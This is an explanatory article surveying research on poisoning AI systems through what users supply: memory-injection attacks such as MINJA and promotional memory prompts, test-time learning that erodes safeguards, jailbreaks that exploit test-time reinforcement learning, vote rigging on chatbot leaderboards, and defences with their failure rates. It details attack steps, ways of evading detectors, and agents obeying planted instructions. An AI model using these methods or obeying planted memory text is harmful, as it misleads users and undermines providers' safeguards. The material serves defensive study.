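Outsiders can get text into an assistant through anything it reads while it works, such as a web page, an email, a shared file or tool output. The text doesn't have to look like an instruction. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a document describes entering a network password on an attacker's website as standard procedure. An assistant told to save useful facts may store this as office policy.

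### Promotional links from ordinary businesses

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to plant recommendations for themselves in AI assistants' memory, a practice it named AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose. The companies were all real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. They came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipes, and one sold security products. Most prompts were instructions to remember a website as a trusted source, but the most aggressive ones contained whole passages of marketing copy.

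These were attempts, and their effect varied by assistant. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entries or whether anyone bought something as a result. In several cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The count shows that the practice had spread well beyond a few experimenters, but not how many users were affected.

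Microsoft notes that many of the websites promoted through saved recommendations have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has saved a site as trusted may also give extra weight to what strangers post there, including further hidden instructions. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as a separate technique.

### When many users share one memory

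Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so that each user can benefit from cases the agent has already handled. For example, hospital staff might share an agent that answers questions about patient records. The agent stores past questions with its reasoning, and uses the most similar ones as examples when it gets a new question.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on assistants with memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. For example, the attacker asks a medical agent about one patient and falsely claims that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, leaving out more of the false claim each time, while the agent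 keeps copying its earlier reasoning. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary-looking question paired with corrupted reasoning. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may receive the second patient's prescriptions.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, all built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, they got the malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack success rate was 76.8%. They argue that shared memory is common in agent software, but one of their examples is mistaken. They describe ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as a way for users to share saved memories. The setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations, and doesn't put one person's memories into another's chats.

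*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) tested the attack again on a medical records agent. When the agent's memory started out empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. After the researchers added six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

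Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system, which could hold millions of records. But the agent retrieves only the entries most similar to the question, so a million records about other patients may give little protection. A newly admitted patient might have no correct entries at all, much like the obscure medicine that few honest users rate. The test was also small, with 50 versions of the attack but only one pair of patients and one question. The agent judged similarity by counting how many characters differed. The test gives good reason to doubt MINJA's 76.8% as an estimate for systems already in use, but 6% isn't a reliable estimate either.

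Both teams attacked laboratory systems, so their results don't show whether anyone has done this to a live service. Agents can also pass information to one another. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text corrupted later answers more often when it came from other agents or from tools than when it came from user input.

### How often planted text changes behaviour

Most of the recent experiments involve private memory and an attacker who can't talk to the assistant directly. In June 2026, Dash and colleagues tested 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) tested five agent designs, each on four models, by sending malicious emails and calendar invitations to agents whose memories already contained a simulated working week. Gao and colleagues' study, also from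 July, covers ten models and 1,227 cases. Yang and colleagues placed one malicious text in the output of a tool and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks.

| Study | Systems | How often the system stored the text | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34% | Changed behaviour in 17% of the cases where it was stored |
| Dash and colleagues | HERMES | 67% | Changed behaviour in 65% of the cases where it was stored |
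| Torres and colleagues | Five agent designs | 98% | Changed behaviour about 60% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | Ten models, three kinds of memory | Not reported as an overall rate | Produced the attacker's answer in 63% of cases |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems | 61–99% | Changed behaviour in 8–21% of all later tasks |

The last column mixes different measurements. Torres and colleagues ended each test with a request that the attacker had prepared for, such as sending an email to a client. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including ones where the planted instruction was barely relevant, so their lower figures don't mean that their systems were safer.

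For the two agents in Dash and colleagues' study, multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Saving information readily and loading it every session help an agent remember its user's preferences, but also make it easier to poison.

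Planted text can spread after it is stored. When an agent follows a malicious instruction, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain a copy of the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems they tested.

Ordinary material already in memory weakened the attack, as it had in the hospital test. When Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 50 harmless conversations before planting the text, every system performed the malicious action less often, and one, Letta, never performed it. But a low rate per task can still add up over long use. In a system called Memora, the planted text affected only about 5% of later tasks, yet 45% of the test runs included at least one affected task.

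### Checks before writing

Developers can try to stop an attack before the assistant saves the text, either by narrowing the rules on what it may save or by adding a detector that looks for hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best one caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it detected 85% of their commanding messages but only 6% of the politely worded ones.

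Sunil and colleagues tested a defence in which a model helps score how trustworthy each candidate memory entry is. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out the attacks but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151. Of those, 54 were malicious, and every one had a perfect trust score.

Even an accurate check can fail if it sees only one entry at a time. An attacker can split a false claim into several notes that each look harmless. For example, they might write in one note that a company has two servers, in another that the new server is faster, and in a third give their own address for it. An attacker can also plant an instruction that takes effect only on a particular occasion, such as the monthly financial report. Gao and colleagues measured how often each kind of attack produced the attacker's answer under different defences. Their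 combined defence checks entries before storing them, filters out unusual ones and considers each entry's source when retrieving it.

| Defence | One false entry | Claim split across entries | Dormant instruction | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
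| Combined defence | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

The consistency check, which compares a new entry with what the memory already holds, stopped most single false entries but missed more of the other types of attack. Ranking by source did little against single entries or dormant instructions but worked much better against split claims, probably because the agent has to retrieve several pieces together and the attack fails if one of them is moved down the list. The combined defence reduced the overall attack success rate from 63% to 11% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

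Torres and colleagues also combined two stages. Their strictest version scores each candidate entry against a seven-point checklist before saving it, then screens entries again at retrieval. Attack success fell below 12% on average with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. In the agent design they examined most closely, a 0-to-1 score for how well answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. These results are encouraging and the loss of usefulness is small, but the attackers didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could write messages that satisfy the checklist.

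Attackers can also target a defence that learns. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes and stores its own security rules after observing harmful behaviour. The attacker provokes a real incident, and the defence responds with a rule that blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. A check for false entries may miss this rule because the defence wrote it in response to a real incident.

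### Labels that record the source

A provenance label records where a memory entry came from. The defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* takes this information from the platform's own records rather than from the model's summary, so the label can remain even if the summary no longer mentions that the entry came from a stranger's email.

The system still has to use the label well. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a defence that ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the request and the trustworthiness of their source. In one experiment, the results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. The defence worked in another, where most of the untrusted material was harmless, but the paper concludes that no weighting of the two scores was usable under the conditions it measured. If trust counts for too little, a close match from an untrusted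 source still ranks first, but if it counts for too much, the assistant loses useful information from such sources.

A simple label would also list the user as the source of the promotional prompts Microsoft found, unless the platform separately recorded that the text came from a link.

### Limits on retrieval

Retrieving fewer entries gives planted text fewer chances to reach the model. In Sunil and colleagues' hospital test, when memory already held correct entries, attacks with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6% of the time if the agent retrieved three entries and 38% if it retrieved ten. But a small limit doesn't help if the planted entries are the closest matches. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time even with a limit of three.

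A system can also have a model inspect each retrieved memory entry and remove suspicious ones. Because most conversations involve no attack, Bhowmik measured how this filter affects ordinary use. It removed 2.2% of the entries it judged, but it removed at least one entry for 14.9% of questions. In a blind review of 50 removals, only two were justified by the entry's content.

The removals caused no detectable loss of accuracy, perhaps because the agent often had other useful memories. The test had only 255 questions, so it could have missed a change of two or three percentage points. The filter increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 3.0%, and running all four defences in the study increased it by 4.5%. One defence, a source check, appeared to have no drawbacks, but the test treated every message as coming from the user, so the check had nothing to block.

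### Checks before acting

The system can also check whether a memory's source has the authority to justify an action. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* combines this check with its source labels. An email from a stranger may be a good source for the time of a meeting, but it shouldn't authorise the agent to send invoices to a new address. The check could stop a dormant instruction that earlier checks missed, because the harmful action is visible by then.

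The check gives less protection against biased answers. If a planted entry only makes an assistant recommend a particular shop, the assistant takes no unusual action that the system could block. The check also relies on correct labels, so it may allow an instruction that the platform has wrongly attributed to the user.

### Review and deletion by the user

Users can often repair a poisoned memory themselves, which they can't do with poisoned weights. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories, delete entries they don't remember creating, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain any surprising recommendation and give references.

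Checking saved memories works best when the planted entry is obvious, such as praise for a company the user has never heard of. A false contact address or a plausible office rule is harder to recognise, especially months later. Many people won't look at all, and Microsoft warns that users who suspect a problem may not know how to check for it. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the instruction into later notes. To find those copies, the system needs a record of which entries it retrieved when it wrote each new one.

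## What if the model learns during the conversation?

A planted memory affects an answer only if the model reads the stored text again. With test-time learning, the conversation changes the model's weights. A chatbot built this way answers a message and then takes a small training step on the text of that message, so an attacker would supply training data just by chatting. The chatbot then answers the next message with slightly different weights.

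### One training step per message

Developers want this for material that a model handles badly, such as medical terms, farming vocabulary or dialect, when nobody has written example answers to train on. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train an adapter to predict the user's own words better. They measure how well the model predicts a text by its perplexity:

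perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token. If it assigned every token a 1-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. The method skips texts with a perplexity below about 20, because the model can already predict them well, and gives more weight to the more surprising ones.

Predicting a question better should not obviously improve the answer, but the same weights produce both. Suppose *g* is the direction in which the weights must move to make the question more likely, and *h* the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. After a small step of size η on the question,

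change in the answer's log-probability ≈ η × (*g* · *h*)

The product *g* · *h* is positive when the two directions are broadly similar. Hu and colleagues computed it for 400 batches of questions and answers, and it was zero or positive in 98.75% of them.

A Llama model with 8 billion weights nearly doubled its score on medical questions, from 0.127 to 0.237, measured by overlap with reference answers. When it had to answer while still learning, updating once every 100 questions, it scored only 0.134. On agriculture questions, however, the model that answered while learning also nearly doubled the original score.

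Chatbots don't yet work this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. In May 2026, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski knew of no commercial service dedicated to test-time training, so they used a fine-tuning service to imitate one in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*. Datawizz (2026) sells a product called Continuous Learning, but it retrains models in batches and tests each update before release.

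Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects stored memories and revised instructions to spread before continuous weight updates, because people can inspect and reverse memories and instructions. It describes continuous weight updates as a problem of trust as well as tooling. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel thinks AI companies are wasting valuable data from deployment, but he also gives the opposing argument that a model that can read six months of work at once may not need to store it in its weights.

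### The same messages with and without learning

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested what an attacker could do to a chatbot that uses the method of Hu and colleagues. They had another model write 100 conversations, each with 12 user messages that begin harmlessly and gradually move towards a harmful request. The simulated service trained an adapter on each of the first 11 messages, but never on the model's replies, and then answered the twelfth. For comparison, the model also received the same 12 messages with its weights fixed.

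The matched session is needed because a gradual conversation can get a model past its restrictions even without any learning. With fixed weights, the final request succeeded in 59% of conversations with Qwen3-8B and 13% with Gemma-4-E4B. Across four open models, weight updates raised the attack success rate for a single answer by 13 percentage points on average. When the researchers drew ten answers to the final request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, the average increase was about 22 points.

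Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so the training step itself might have caused the increase. To test this, Feng and colleagues kept the attacker's messages in the conversation but trained the adapter on other text. The table gives attack success with ten answers.

| Text the model learned from | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
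| None (weights fixed) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% |
| The attacker's messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% |
| Harmless messages on the same subject | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| Harmful messages on another subject | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% |
| Harmless messages on another subject | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% |

Most of the increase disappeared with the replacement texts. The text had its full effect only when it was both harmful and on the subject of the final request.

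Learning also changed the model's earlier replies, which it then read before answering the final request. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers separated the two effects by combining the conversation from one session with the weights from the other. With ten answers, the success rate with the original weights was 67% after the ordinary conversation and 80% after the one produced while learning. The changed weights added only four or five percentage points in either case. With single answers, though, the weights mattered more than the conversation. With no conversation before the final request, the changed weights raised the ten-answer success rate from 5% to 35%.

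A jailbreak against a model with fixed weights can work better than one that exploits test-time learning. Feng and colleagues also tried a five-message jailbreak that disguises the harmful request as an analogy. When the models' weights were fixed, it succeeded on 35% of single answers from Llama and 40% from Gemma, compared with 31% and 23% for the 12-message attack with learning. Updating the weights didn't consistently help the analogy attack, probably because its early messages contain nothing harmful for the model to learn from.

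All four models are small. Antonelli and colleagues studied a simpler case where the model trains on one harmful request, answers it, and returns to its original weights. This raised the average success rate with ten answers from 4% to 17% across seven models, but had little effect on the two largest, which have 32 billion and 70 billion weights. But when the attacker could also supply a few harmful examples to train on, the success rate on those two reached 78% and 94%.

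### Checking the messages or the weights

A provider could screen each message before the model learns from it, or examine the weights afterwards. Feng and colleagues tried both. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, read each message separately and flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. Any attack that relies on training the model with harmful text has to send that text through the screen. But the attackers in this test did not know about the screen or try to evade it. Screening would disrupt honest users more if it often flagged ordinary messages, especially if the provider ended the conversation at the first flag, as in this test.

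The second defence came from Antonelli and colleagues. The provider keeps a secret set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer, and measures the perplexity of these openings before and after an update. The detector calculates

score = average fall in perplexity ÷ standard deviation of the falls

A high score means harmful answers became more likely across the whole set. Antonelli and colleagues tested the score on updates that taught the model to comply with harmful requests in general. It detected every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates.

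Feng and colleagues tested the same detector only on Qwen3-8B, where it missed all 100 attack conversations, including the 73 that succeeded. Each attack mainly affected the model's answers to the request made in that conversation. When given that request with no earlier messages, the model with changed weights gave a harmful answer 8% of the time. For the other 99 requests, the rate was 2.1%, compared with 1% before any learning. If perplexity falls a lot for a few questions and hardly at all for the rest, the average fall is small relative to the standard deviation, and the detector's score stays low.

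Checking after every message did not solve the problem. At the original threshold, the detector flagged 80% of attack conversations and 81% of ordinary ones. After the researchers adjusted the threshold to limit false alarms to 2%, it flagged no conversations of either kind.

### When the most common answer earns the reward

In test-time reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of the user's words. It answers the same question many times, treats the most common result as correct, and is rewarded for answers that match it. This needs no answer key. It often works for mathematics because right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on competition problems from 24.0% to 37.7%.

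The researchers then poisoned the stream of questions by adding 60 jailbreak prompts for every 100 mathematics problems. Most models became safer. Across five models and three sets of jailbreak prompts, attack success fell in 13 of 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. However, all five models lost some or all of their improvement in mathematics, and for three of them, at least one set of prompts left the model worse at mathematics than before any learning.

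Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies whichever behaviour is already dominant, but in one of their own results, a model that gave harmful answers 74% of the time ended at 0%. A better explanation is their observation that the vote compares only the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they are a minority.

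An attacker can remove that advantage by combining a harmful request with a mathematics problem in one prompt. Compliant answers then also share an ending, the solution to the problem, and the reward for solving it applies to the harmful text too. Training on such prompts raised the success rate of a separate set of jailbreaks against an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 1% to 45%. With different harmful requests, the increase disappeared before training ended, so the attack isn't reliable.

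A filter that withheld the reward unless the answer ended in a number worked against ordinary jailbreak prompts in a test, but the combined prompts got past it. Harmless data could also weaken safety. After the researchers added ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks, all five models complied with harmful requests more often, and one model's compliance rate rose from 4% to 20%.

### Learning to resist an attack

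Learning from attackers can also protect a model if something other than the attacker's text determines what it learns. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for continual learning as a service, presents a prototype that improves an AI agent while people use it. The system stores each interaction with a score from a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent did what it should. It trains in the background and repeatedly loads a new adapter into the live agent.

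In the experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-8B had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model changed its approach as the agent improved. The agent kept to its rules in 27.2% of 100 scenarios before any learning, and in 75.2% after learning from the scored interactions. When it was only given past interactions to read, without any change to its weights, it kept to them in 24.1%.

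The 75.2% score includes scenarios the agent had trained on. The researchers presented the scenarios in five groups and also tested the agent on groups it had not yet reached, where it averaged 61.2%. This is still more than double the starting rate, so the agent had learned more than the answers to particular attacks. The loss of mathematical ability in the previous experiment makes it plausible that the agent became less helpful to honest users, but these scores measure only rule-following under attack.

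The attacker's messages in this test determined which situations the agent practised on. They could not influence the verifier, whose rules decided which replies earned a reward. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker's words were the training target. A rule-based verifier works when a program can check the replies, but few programs can check whether medical advice is sound. Fallah and colleagues plan to replace the fixed verifier with signals from the agent's surroundings and judgements by other models. If those signals include users' text, attackers could regain some influence over what the agent learns.

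### If the changes outlast the session

Feng and colleagues discarded the adapter at the end of each session, so an attack changed nothing for other users. As with an ordinary jailbreak, the risk was that the attacker might use the harmful answer against outsiders. The researchers did not test what would happen if a provider kept the changes, so the consequences described here are inferences from their results and related experiments.

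Researchers already aim to personalise models continually to individual users, for example in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). A provider might do this by keeping one adapter per account. A new conversation would then start with the old adapter but no earlier messages, much like the test in which changed weights raised success from 5% to 35%. An attacker could prepare the account once and return to it later, although honest messages in between might undo some of the effect.

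The account's owner could also become the victim. If they pasted a stranger's email into the chat, the model would train on it. The owner could not find and delete what the model learned from the email, as they could with a saved memory. The provider could discard the adapter, but the assistant would then lose everything else it had learned about the owner.

Merging the adapters into one model would let each attack reach all users but would also weaken it. In a plain average of 1,000 adapters, one malicious adapter has a thousandth of its original effect. In the model-replacement attack on federated learning, the attacker multiplies their update to offset the averaging, but they could not do so here because the provider would calculate the updates. They might gain some influence by writing unusual text, since the method of Hu and colleagues weights each message in proportion to its perplexity.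 They could also use many accounts under false identities (Sybil accounts). In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a study of language models trained by federated learning, the shared model became significantly less safe when 20% of participants were malicious. An attacker would struggle to control that share of a popular chatbot's users.

But a much smaller group might be enough on a rare subject, such as the obscure medicine. The attack by Feng and colleagues mostly affected one request, so a test that averages over many harmful questions could miss the change, just as the perplexity detector did.

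## How can providers limit what users teach a model?

Before training on user data, a provider can decide who may contribute, how much each person's ratings count, and which ratings to throw away. These controls make an attack harder, but someone who can run enough convincing accounts may still succeed. The best measurements come from public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes, because researchers can simulate an attack on the published votes without affecting the live site.

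### Fake votes on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and the user votes for the better one. The site turns all the votes into one score per model using the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that people prefer model A to model B = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, and the site chooses the scores that best fit the votes.

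To rig a leaderboard based on users' votes, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this with over 95% accuracy for most models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, using little more than counts of the words in each answer. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when a chosen model appears, and nearly always votes for it.

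In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient method. The formula links all the scores, so even a vote between two other models can help the attacker's model. If that model ranks just below model B, any vote against B helps it. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested similar attacks on a smaller set of votes.

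| Study | Votes in the dataset | Fake votes | Result for the promoted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | 381 | From 129th place to 125th |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | 3,127 | From fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues, targeting one model | About 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about 4 places on average |
| Min and colleagues, using every pairing | About 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
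| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Up 2 or 3 places |

Huang and colleagues count only the pairings where the attacker voted, while Min and colleagues count every pairing. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the climb from fifth place to first took about 206,000 pairings, including those where the attacker didn't vote.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of fake votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. For language models, however, Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned examples worked regardless of the amount of clean data. The results probably differ because honest votes on any subject affect the same leaderboard scores, so all of them counteract the fake ones. Someone who attacks a chatbot's answers about an obscure medicine only has to outweigh the honest ratings about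 that medicine.

### Accounts and rate limits

Huang and colleagues estimate the price of an attack as

cost = (*N*/*m*, rounded up) × price of an account + *N* × price of an action + cost of identifying the models

where *N* is the number of actions and *m* is how many the site allows per account. With no limits or other defences, one account is enough, and the attacker pays only about $440 to build the tool that identifies models.

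If an account costs $1 and the site allows 100 prompts per account, the 206,000 pairings require 2,060 accounts and cost $2,060. A limit of ten prompts would raise the cost to $20,600. Honest users might hardly notice such a limit, since the average user in the dataset cast only 3.5 votes.

The same limit would protect a chatbot much less, because a chatbot user chooses the subject and can rate almost every answer, while a leaderboard attacker has to wait for the right model to appear. Planting 300 ratings would take about 300 conversations, which would require 30 accounts and cost $30.

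The provider therefore has to make each account harder to get. It can ask for a phone number or a payment card, which most honest users already have. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. A provider could also train only on ratings from paying customers or from accounts older than, say, 90 days. The waiting period gives the provider time to notice a burst of registrations, but a patient attacker can register early or buy old accounts. These rules also exclude ratings from honest users who are new or can't pay.

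Providers can also make every action cost something, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated programs. Rejecting repeated prompts could cost a leaderboard attacker more, because the attacker would have to build a new identification tool for each prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues built a tool that also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so an attacker might avoid most of this expense.

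A chatbot attacker only needs to reword the prompts, with no model to identify. In the two-choice tests by Hillel and colleagues, several wordings worked about as well as one.

### Searching for suspicious voters

Min and colleagues tried a simple rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical responses in a row. The rule removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the promoted model was absent. An attacker can evade it by voting at random in pairings without that model.

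Huang and colleagues designed a test that also catches random voting. It takes the probability that an honest user would have cast each of an account's votes, multiplies these probabilities, and compares the result with those of simulated honest accounts. It flags the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated accounts look as unusual. If a site applied the test once to 477,000 honest users, the number in the dataset, it would wrongly flag about 4,800 of them even if the test worked as intended.

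An attacker can evade this test by voting in line with the public ranking in pairings that don't matter to them, or by mixing in honest votes. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, casting about 20% of votes honestly cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them is easier to detect. Altering the scores more improved detection but made the leaderboard less accurate. Chatbot providers don't usually publish a tally of their users' ratings, so attackers have less to copy, but attackers can still use the product normally and rate answers on other subjects honestly.

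Both tests look at one account at a time. Rate limits push attackers to use many accounts, each of which may cast too few votes to look unusual. A provider therefore also has to compare accounts, for example by looking for groups that registered together and rated the same rare subject.

Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes, whoever cast them. Their strictest filter discarded any vote against a model with more than a 70% expected chance of winning. The promoted model still rose six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest filter. The strict filter also discards honest votes. If 25% of people prefer the weaker of two models, it deletes all their votes, and the stronger model seems to win every time.

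Deleting votes can itself change a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their effect, changed the top of a leaderboard.

In one attack that Fleisig and colleagues tested, the attacker votes honestly for the better answer but chooses questions that the promoted model answers well. In their simulation, adding up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. The site could look for a sudden cluster of Hungarian prompts, but real Hungarian speakers would produce a cluster too.

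### Caps on each account

In the earlier example, 300 false approvals raised support for a claim about an obscure medicine from 10% to 77.5%, because honest users had rated it only 100 times. Suppose those 300 approvals came from three accounts. If the provider counted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, only 15 of the false approvals would count, making up 13% of the 115 counted ratings. But if the attacker used 60 accounts, all 300 would count.

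The table shows support for the false claim when the attacker submits 300 ratings in total and no honest user exceeds the cap.

| Attacker's accounts | No cap | Five ratings per account | One rating per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 12.6% |
| 17 | 77.5% | 51.4% | 23.1% |
| 60 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 43.8% |
| 300 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Caps therefore work best when accounts are expensive. They also have to apply to each subject separately, since an overall limit of 100 ratings per account would have allowed all 300 ratings from the three accounts. The provider then has to group ratings by subject, and an attacker may be able to get around the cap by wording questions on the same subject so that they fall into different groups.

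If a provider limits how many corrections it accepts from each user, the honest users most affected are those who know a subject well. With a limit of five, a pharmacist who corrects 40 answers about a medicine would have only five of those corrections counted.

A provider could also refuse to train on a subject until, say, 500 established accounts have rated it. This would have stopped the attack on the medicine, but it would also have held back the 90 honest ratings that rejected the claim.

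### Other ways to combine ratings

A trimmed average leaves out the highest and lowest values, which protects against very large numbers, but thumbs-up ratings have no such extremes. If the provider drops the top and bottom 10% of the 400 ratings on the medicine, it removes 40 approvals and 40 rejections, and support for the false claim rises from 77.5% to 84%.

Giving more weight to ratings from trusted users is more promising. Huang and colleagues describe reputation scores, based on how someone has voted in the past, as a common way to protect voting systems. If ratings from new accounts count a tenth as much as those from established ones, 300 false approvals from new accounts count as 30, and support for the claim is only 31%. However, an attacker can build up trust by rating honestly for a few months, and honest newcomers have little influence until they have built up trust too.

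Some leaderboard defences could make a chatbot easier to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering the Hungarian attack by sorting prompts into groups and weighting the groups equally. This limits how much a large number of prompts in one language can change a model's overall score. But a chatbot attacker may care only about the medicine, and equal weighting would give the 400 ratings on that subject as much total influence as 100,000 ratings on another.

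### Preference tuning that allows for wrong labels

People misclick and make mistakes, so researchers have developed versions of preference tuning that expect some labels to be wrong. *ROPO* (2024) proves how random errors affect DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. If a share *P* of people truly prefer the first response and a share *η* of the labels are reversed at random, the model learns a preference of

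*P* + (1 − 2*P*)*η*

For example, if *P* is 90% and *η* is 20%, the model learns a preference of only 74%.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a correction for providers who know the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

robust loss = [(1 − *η*) × loss with the label as given − *η* × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2*η*)

On average, this cancels the effect of random errors. The preference the model learns becomes (observed share − *η*)/(1 − 2*η*), so in the example it goes from 74% back to 90%. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that the method coped with flipped labels better than the alternatives tested, both on film reviews and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers.

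Correcting for random label errors can strengthen an attack, because an attacker's labels are not random. Suppose a provider collects preference pairs about a medicine and 77.5% of them favour a false claim. With an error rate of 20%, the correction raises this share to about 96%. The method relies on most labels being right, so it treats the honest minority as mistakes.

Choosing a better error rate doesn't solve the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real labelling errors. In the medicine example, false ratings make up about 0.03% of the whole dataset but 75% of the ratings on that subject, so no single rate is right for both the dataset and the subject. The formula is also undefined at 50%, where the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information.

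Other methods don't need to know the error rate. Distributionally robust methods prepare for the worst case within a range of possible errors, but *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the standard ones overly conservative. Another approach estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts that label's weight. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), existing methods of this kind deal less explicitly with pairs that give no useful information about people's preferences. The artificial prompts in the attack by Hillel and colleagues could produce such pairs, because the model picks its answer at random.

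### Filtering what people submit

A provider could try to remove ratings given in such contrived situations. One sign is a prompt that already contains, almost word for word, the answer the user then rates. Discarding such ratings would take away the main tool of the attack by Hillel and colleagues. But they didn't test any defence, and many honest prompts also contain most of the answer, such as a request to proofread a paragraph or a multiple-choice question.

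Provenance records can help with ratings as well as with an assistant's memory. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies keep auditable records of their training data and its origin. For a rating, the record could include the account, the date and the version of the model that wrote the answer. If the provider discovers a false claim, it can look up which accounts approved it and what else they rated, although the records don't reveal which ratings are dishonest.

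*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) proposes similar measures for text collected from the web. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flag user comments that appear between two visits to the same page.

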